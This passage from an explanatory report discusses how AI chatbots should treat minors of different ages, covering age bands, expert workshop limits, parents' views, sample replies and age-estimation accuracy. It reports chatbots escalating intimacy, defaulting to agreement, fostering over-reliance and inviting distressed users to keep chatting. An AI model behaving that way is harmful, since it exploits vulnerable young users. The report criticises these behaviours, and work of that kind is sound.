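| 16–17 | Approaching adulthood | What would change, and to check with an adult or another source if unsure |

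The child has more say in each older age band, and the adult goes from making the decision to being available for advice. The same approach would suit a chatbot's memory, which is partly a privacy setting. A 9-year-old who tried to turn it on would have to get a parent, while a 16-year-old would read a short explanation and choose.

The Code covers personal data, so it doesn't set limits on how affectionate a chatbot may be in each age band. It presents the bands as a guide to what children of those ages can typically do, with allowance for individual differences. A service that can't establish users' ages with enough certainty for the risks involved should apply the Code's protections to everyone.

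### Limits that experts would apply to all minors

Neugnot-Cerioli's synthesis on adolescents and human-like AI deals directly with relationships. She drew on consultations with AI companies, researchers and young people, a two-day workshop for industry and child experts, and a discussion with OpenAI, Google, UNICEF and others at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025.

In one workshop exercise, small groups wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend was jealous of her other friends. Both advised her to talk calmly, explain how the jealousy feels, and set a boundary if it continues. The more intense reply added an invented memory of jealousy at the teenager's age, a promise of support, and a request to report back on what the friend said. Participants consistently judged the more intense versions riskier, although a filter that checked only the advice would have passed both replies.

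The workshop agreed on seven things that AI systems should not do with anyone under 18, as Neugnot-Cerioli reports:

- present themselves as romantic or sexual partners;
- encourage over-reliance or exclusivity;
- leave it unclear that they are not human;
- agree with the user by default;
- respond incautiously when they know little about the situation;
- handle self-harm and similar topics without directing the user to human help;
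- discourage the user from leaving.

Participants in the workshop described by Neugnot-Cerioli could not agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express, because warmth may help one teenager seek support and make another more dependent. They also left open how to adjust protections to a young person's stage of development, which Neugnot-Cerioli lists as a research priority. Neugnot-Cerioli cautions that the workshop produced a prototype, with no proof of long-term effects. The workshop considered only adolescents, so it offers little guidance on 10-year-olds, and young people had no formal role in its method or decisions.

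### What parents and psychology experts would allow

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, asked adults to judge real conversations. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 chat logs from Character.AI, from which the researchers chose eight excerpts. They interviewed five people about the excerpts in a pilot and 21 in the main study, which included eight parents and 13 people with a degree or work experience in developmental psychology. Each read four excerpts and thought aloud about benefits and risks.

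Participants disagreed most about romance. Twelve thought romantic role-play could be acceptable under some conditions, and six considered it wrong for anyone under 18. Those who accepted it compared it to teen romance novels, and many of them thought crushes and flirting were suitable from about 12 or 13. Some would allow kissing between 14 and 17, while others would wait until 18. There was strong consensus against sexually explicit content for any minor. Several participants said that maturity should matter more than age.

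This contradicts both the workshop's rule against any romance and the laws in New York and California. The comparison with novels is partly fair, because teenagers do learn about love from fiction, but a chatbot can also flirt back and adjust its next line to a particular user. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study saw this difference, and they worried most when the AI had started or escalated the intimacy. If companies can't reliably prevent this, a complete ban on romance is easier to defend than a graded one.

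Parents and experts also assessed danger differently. Parents tended to treat a single worrying event, such as a flirtatious line or a mention of self-harm, as high risk. Experts looked for patterns, such as hours of use every day or repeated references to self-harm. Some parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters, and one wanted to hear about even the most minor conversation. The experts would alert parents only in a crisis, not for ordinary sadness or loneliness. One predicted that no teenager would willingly use a service that logged everything for parents.

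OpenAI's alerts may not satisfy either group. Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in explicit terms for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. It received four alerts in weeks of testing on other accounts, so it thinks that alerts depend on an account's history. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, though some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Looking for patterns makes sense for loneliness, but a child's request for a suicide plan should trigger an alert whatever the account's history.

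The parents also wanted film-style ratings for characters and a set of levels, each with five to ten examples of what it would allow, so that one family could permit flirtatious characters and another could block them. Such levels would be clearer than a setting called "teen". But the sample was small and the interviews covered only adults' views, so the study can't show how common these views are or what teenagers would accept.

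### One message from users of 10, 14 and 17

As an illustration, three users aged 10, 14 and 17 each write to a general assistant, "You're the only one I can talk to." The 10-year-old is using an account that a parent set up. Nobody has tested the replies below, and other reasonable people would write different ones.

A distressed message from a minor could follow a quarrel at school or come from a child whose family is hurting her, so each reply should ask whether she is safe, in words that suit her age. Follow-up questions can keep someone chatting, but counsellors also use them to find out what is wrong. After the August launch, ChatGPT almost stopped asking questions in its replies to the crisis messages that Common Sense Media sent, but it still invited the user to continue the conversation. A better rule would allow questions about safety and discourage those meant only to prolong the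 chat.

After that question, the assistant might say:

- **Age 10:** "That sounds hard. I'm a computer program, so I can't look after you like a person can. Which grown-up do you like talking to? You could tell them today."
- **Age 14:** "That sounds lonely. I'm a program, so I can help you think, but I can't care about you as a friend would. Is there an adult or a friend you could try? I can help you plan how to start."
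- **Age 17:** "That sounds lonely. I'm a program, and I tend to agree with people, so I can't replace someone who knows you. Who you tell is up to you. A helpline is one way to start if you don't want to tell anyone you know."

| | Age 10 | Age 14 | Age 17 | Principle behind the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Kind and brief | Kind, with practical help | Kind, with room for a longer discussion | Best interests: a young child may be more likely to treat the chatbot as a real friend |
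| What it says about itself | It is a program and can't look after her | It can't care as a friend would, and the company keeps what she writes | The same, and its agreement is weak evidence that she is right | Informed agreement: the explanation should fit what she can understand |
| Memory | Off | Off unless she and a parent, or another suitable adult, agree | Off until she chooses it, and easy to delete | Parental permission, which recedes as competence grows |
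| Respect for her choice | She chooses which adult to tell | She chooses whom to tell and how | She may decide not to tell anyone yet | Evolving capacities |
| Referral | A parent, teacher or other adult, today | A trusted adult, who need not be a parent, or a helpline | A friend, counsellor or helpline she can contact herself | Protection: a younger child depends more on adults to get help |

If any of the three is in immediate danger, the assistant should direct her to emergency help, and memory limits shouldn't stop it from using what she wrote earlier about the danger. It shouldn't tell any of them that it will always be there. The workshop's seven limits would apply at every age.

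The replies to the 14- and 17-year-olds are much alike. Confessing loneliness is emotional, and Icenogle and colleagues found that self-restraint keeps developing past 18, so the 17-year-old has no strong claim to a more affectionate chatbot. She has a better claim to control over whom she tells, what the chatbot remembers, and whether it gives her a blunt opinion of her essay. OpenAI's single mode for both ages is therefore easier to justify for tone than for settings.

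Some people would object to these differences. A parent, like some in Yu and colleagues' study, might want to know that a 17-year-old had nobody to talk to. The 14-year-old might have a good reason to want the chatbot to remember their conversations, but no adult she could safely ask. New York's law would also stop the 17-year-old from using memory to continue a personal conversation the next day.

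### How companies estimate age

All of this depends on age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user enters a birth date | A child can lie |
| Prediction from behaviour | Software looks at topics, times of use and other signals | It requires analysing what people do, and it makes mistakes |
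| Face estimation | Software estimates age from a selfie | It is least useful near the age limit |
| Identity documents | A company checks a passport or similar | It is intrusive, and some people have no document |
| A parent's confirmation | A parent sets up the account or device | It depends on an attentive and honest parent |

ChatGPT combines several of these. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that the company was rolling out age prediction for consumer accounts. The software uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she uses ChatGPT, and how long her account has existed. A prediction can move a user into the teenage mode even if she gave an adult's birth date. OpenAI has said it will use this mode when it is unsure of a user's age.

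An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions or prove their age through another company, Persona, with a live selfie, an identity document or both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once the user has proved their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

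### How accurate the estimates are

OpenAI conceded in September 2025 that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company's age-prediction feature classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Staff were worried because OpenAI planned to let adults generate erotic content.

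Common Sense Media's tests had worse results. On several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers posed as young adolescents for seven days. They sent about 1,000 messages about subjects such as puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the teenage mode. The system may need more than a week of use, during which a 13-year-old could confide a lot in the chatbot, or it may have detected signs that the testers were adults.

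Age-detection errors also affect adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom ChatGPT had put in its teenage mode and who objected that proving their age would invade their privacy. The 12% figure doesn't show how many adults are misclassified.

Face estimation has been tested more openly, and its limits are clearer. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST evaluated six programs and found that the average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 years a decade earlier. That is about the age difference between the 14- and 17-year-olds in the illustration. These programs can usually tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but they can't reliably sort teenagers into the Children's Code bands.

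### A million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10% of whom are minors. Its system correctly classifies 90% of the minors and 95% of the adults. Both of these rates are invented, though the one for minors is close to the figure the Journal reported.

| | Classed as minors | Classed as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
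| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies 94.5% of users correctly, but it misses 10,000 minors, and a third of the people it places in the restricted version (45,000 of 135,000) are adults. There are so many more adults than minors that even a small error rate affects many of them. If only 2% of users were minors, the same system would restrict 49,000 adults and 18,000 minors, so nearly three in four of the people it restricted would be adults.

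The company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it classed users as minors on weaker evidence, it might miss only 5,000 minors but wrongly restrict 90,000 adults. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Restricting an adult usually does less harm than giving a minor a romantic chatbot, and the adult can undo the error by proving their age. This supports OpenAI's policy of choosing the teenage mode when a user's age is in doubt. The policy works less well for adults who have no identity documents or won't send a company a picture of their face.

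Teenagers who want adult features would be overrepresented among the 10,000 missed minors, because they have the most reason to lie about their age and avoid correction. The same incentive weakens one of OpenAI's remedies. If the company wrongly decides that a teenager has turned 18, it may notify her linked parent, but OpenAI says only the teenager can verify her age. A 16-year-old who likes the adult version may not do so.

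More age bands would create more chances for error. A system that struggles to separate minors from adults would also have to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, who write about much the same things at much the same times of day. Mistakes between the bands would do less damage if the most important limits applied to every minor. A 14-year-old who passed for 17 might then use the chatbot's memory feature without a parent's agreement, but the chatbot still wouldn't profess to love her. Companies could reasonably rely on a stated birth date or a parent's confirmation to place minors in a band, and save intrusive checks for the boundary at 18.

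### Estimating maturity instead of age

Even a perfect age check would establish only a user's age, not their maturity. In the Dutch hospital study, some children between about 9½ and 11 were competent and others were not, and people of the same age differ widely in self-restraint. A chatbot company has hundreds of pages of some teenagers' writing, so it could try to estimate their maturity directly. It might look at whether they consider consequences, recognise other people's views, or can stop when they say they will.

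Adjusting a chatbot's behaviour to the individual could be fairer than relying on age alone. A thoughtful 14-year-old could have more freedom, and a 17-year-old who was becoming isolated could have more protection. The experts in Yu and colleagues' study judged risk by patterns over time, which can't be seen without keeping some record. Companies already analyse conversations to predict age and detect crises, so arguably they should use the same information to treat each young person more appropriately.

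But the company would have to build a psychological profile of every child, including those with nothing wrong with them. Under the Children's Code, services should turn profiling off by default for children unless they have a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. The company could also keep a profile after it has served its purpose, for example after the child has grown up.

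An estimate based on a user's chats might not measure maturity. A fluent writer who neglects her friends and sleep could score well, while a sensible boy could score badly because he has dyslexia. Teenagers would soon learn which phrases sound grown-up. No published test has shown that software can assess a child's competence from ordinary chats. A company that earns more from users with fewer restrictions would also have a financial reason to rate users as mature.

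The case for using conversations is much stronger when the result can only add protection. If the software wrongly flags a 17-year-old as distressed, she sees a helpline number she didn't need, but if it wrongly rates a 13-year-old as mature, she loses protections she does need. A company could therefore look for signs of danger, delete the results quickly, and never use them to unlock more intimate features. A teenager who wanted more freedom than her age group allowed could ask a parent or, like Daniel, a school counsellor, who could learn far more by talking to her than a company could by scoring her messages.
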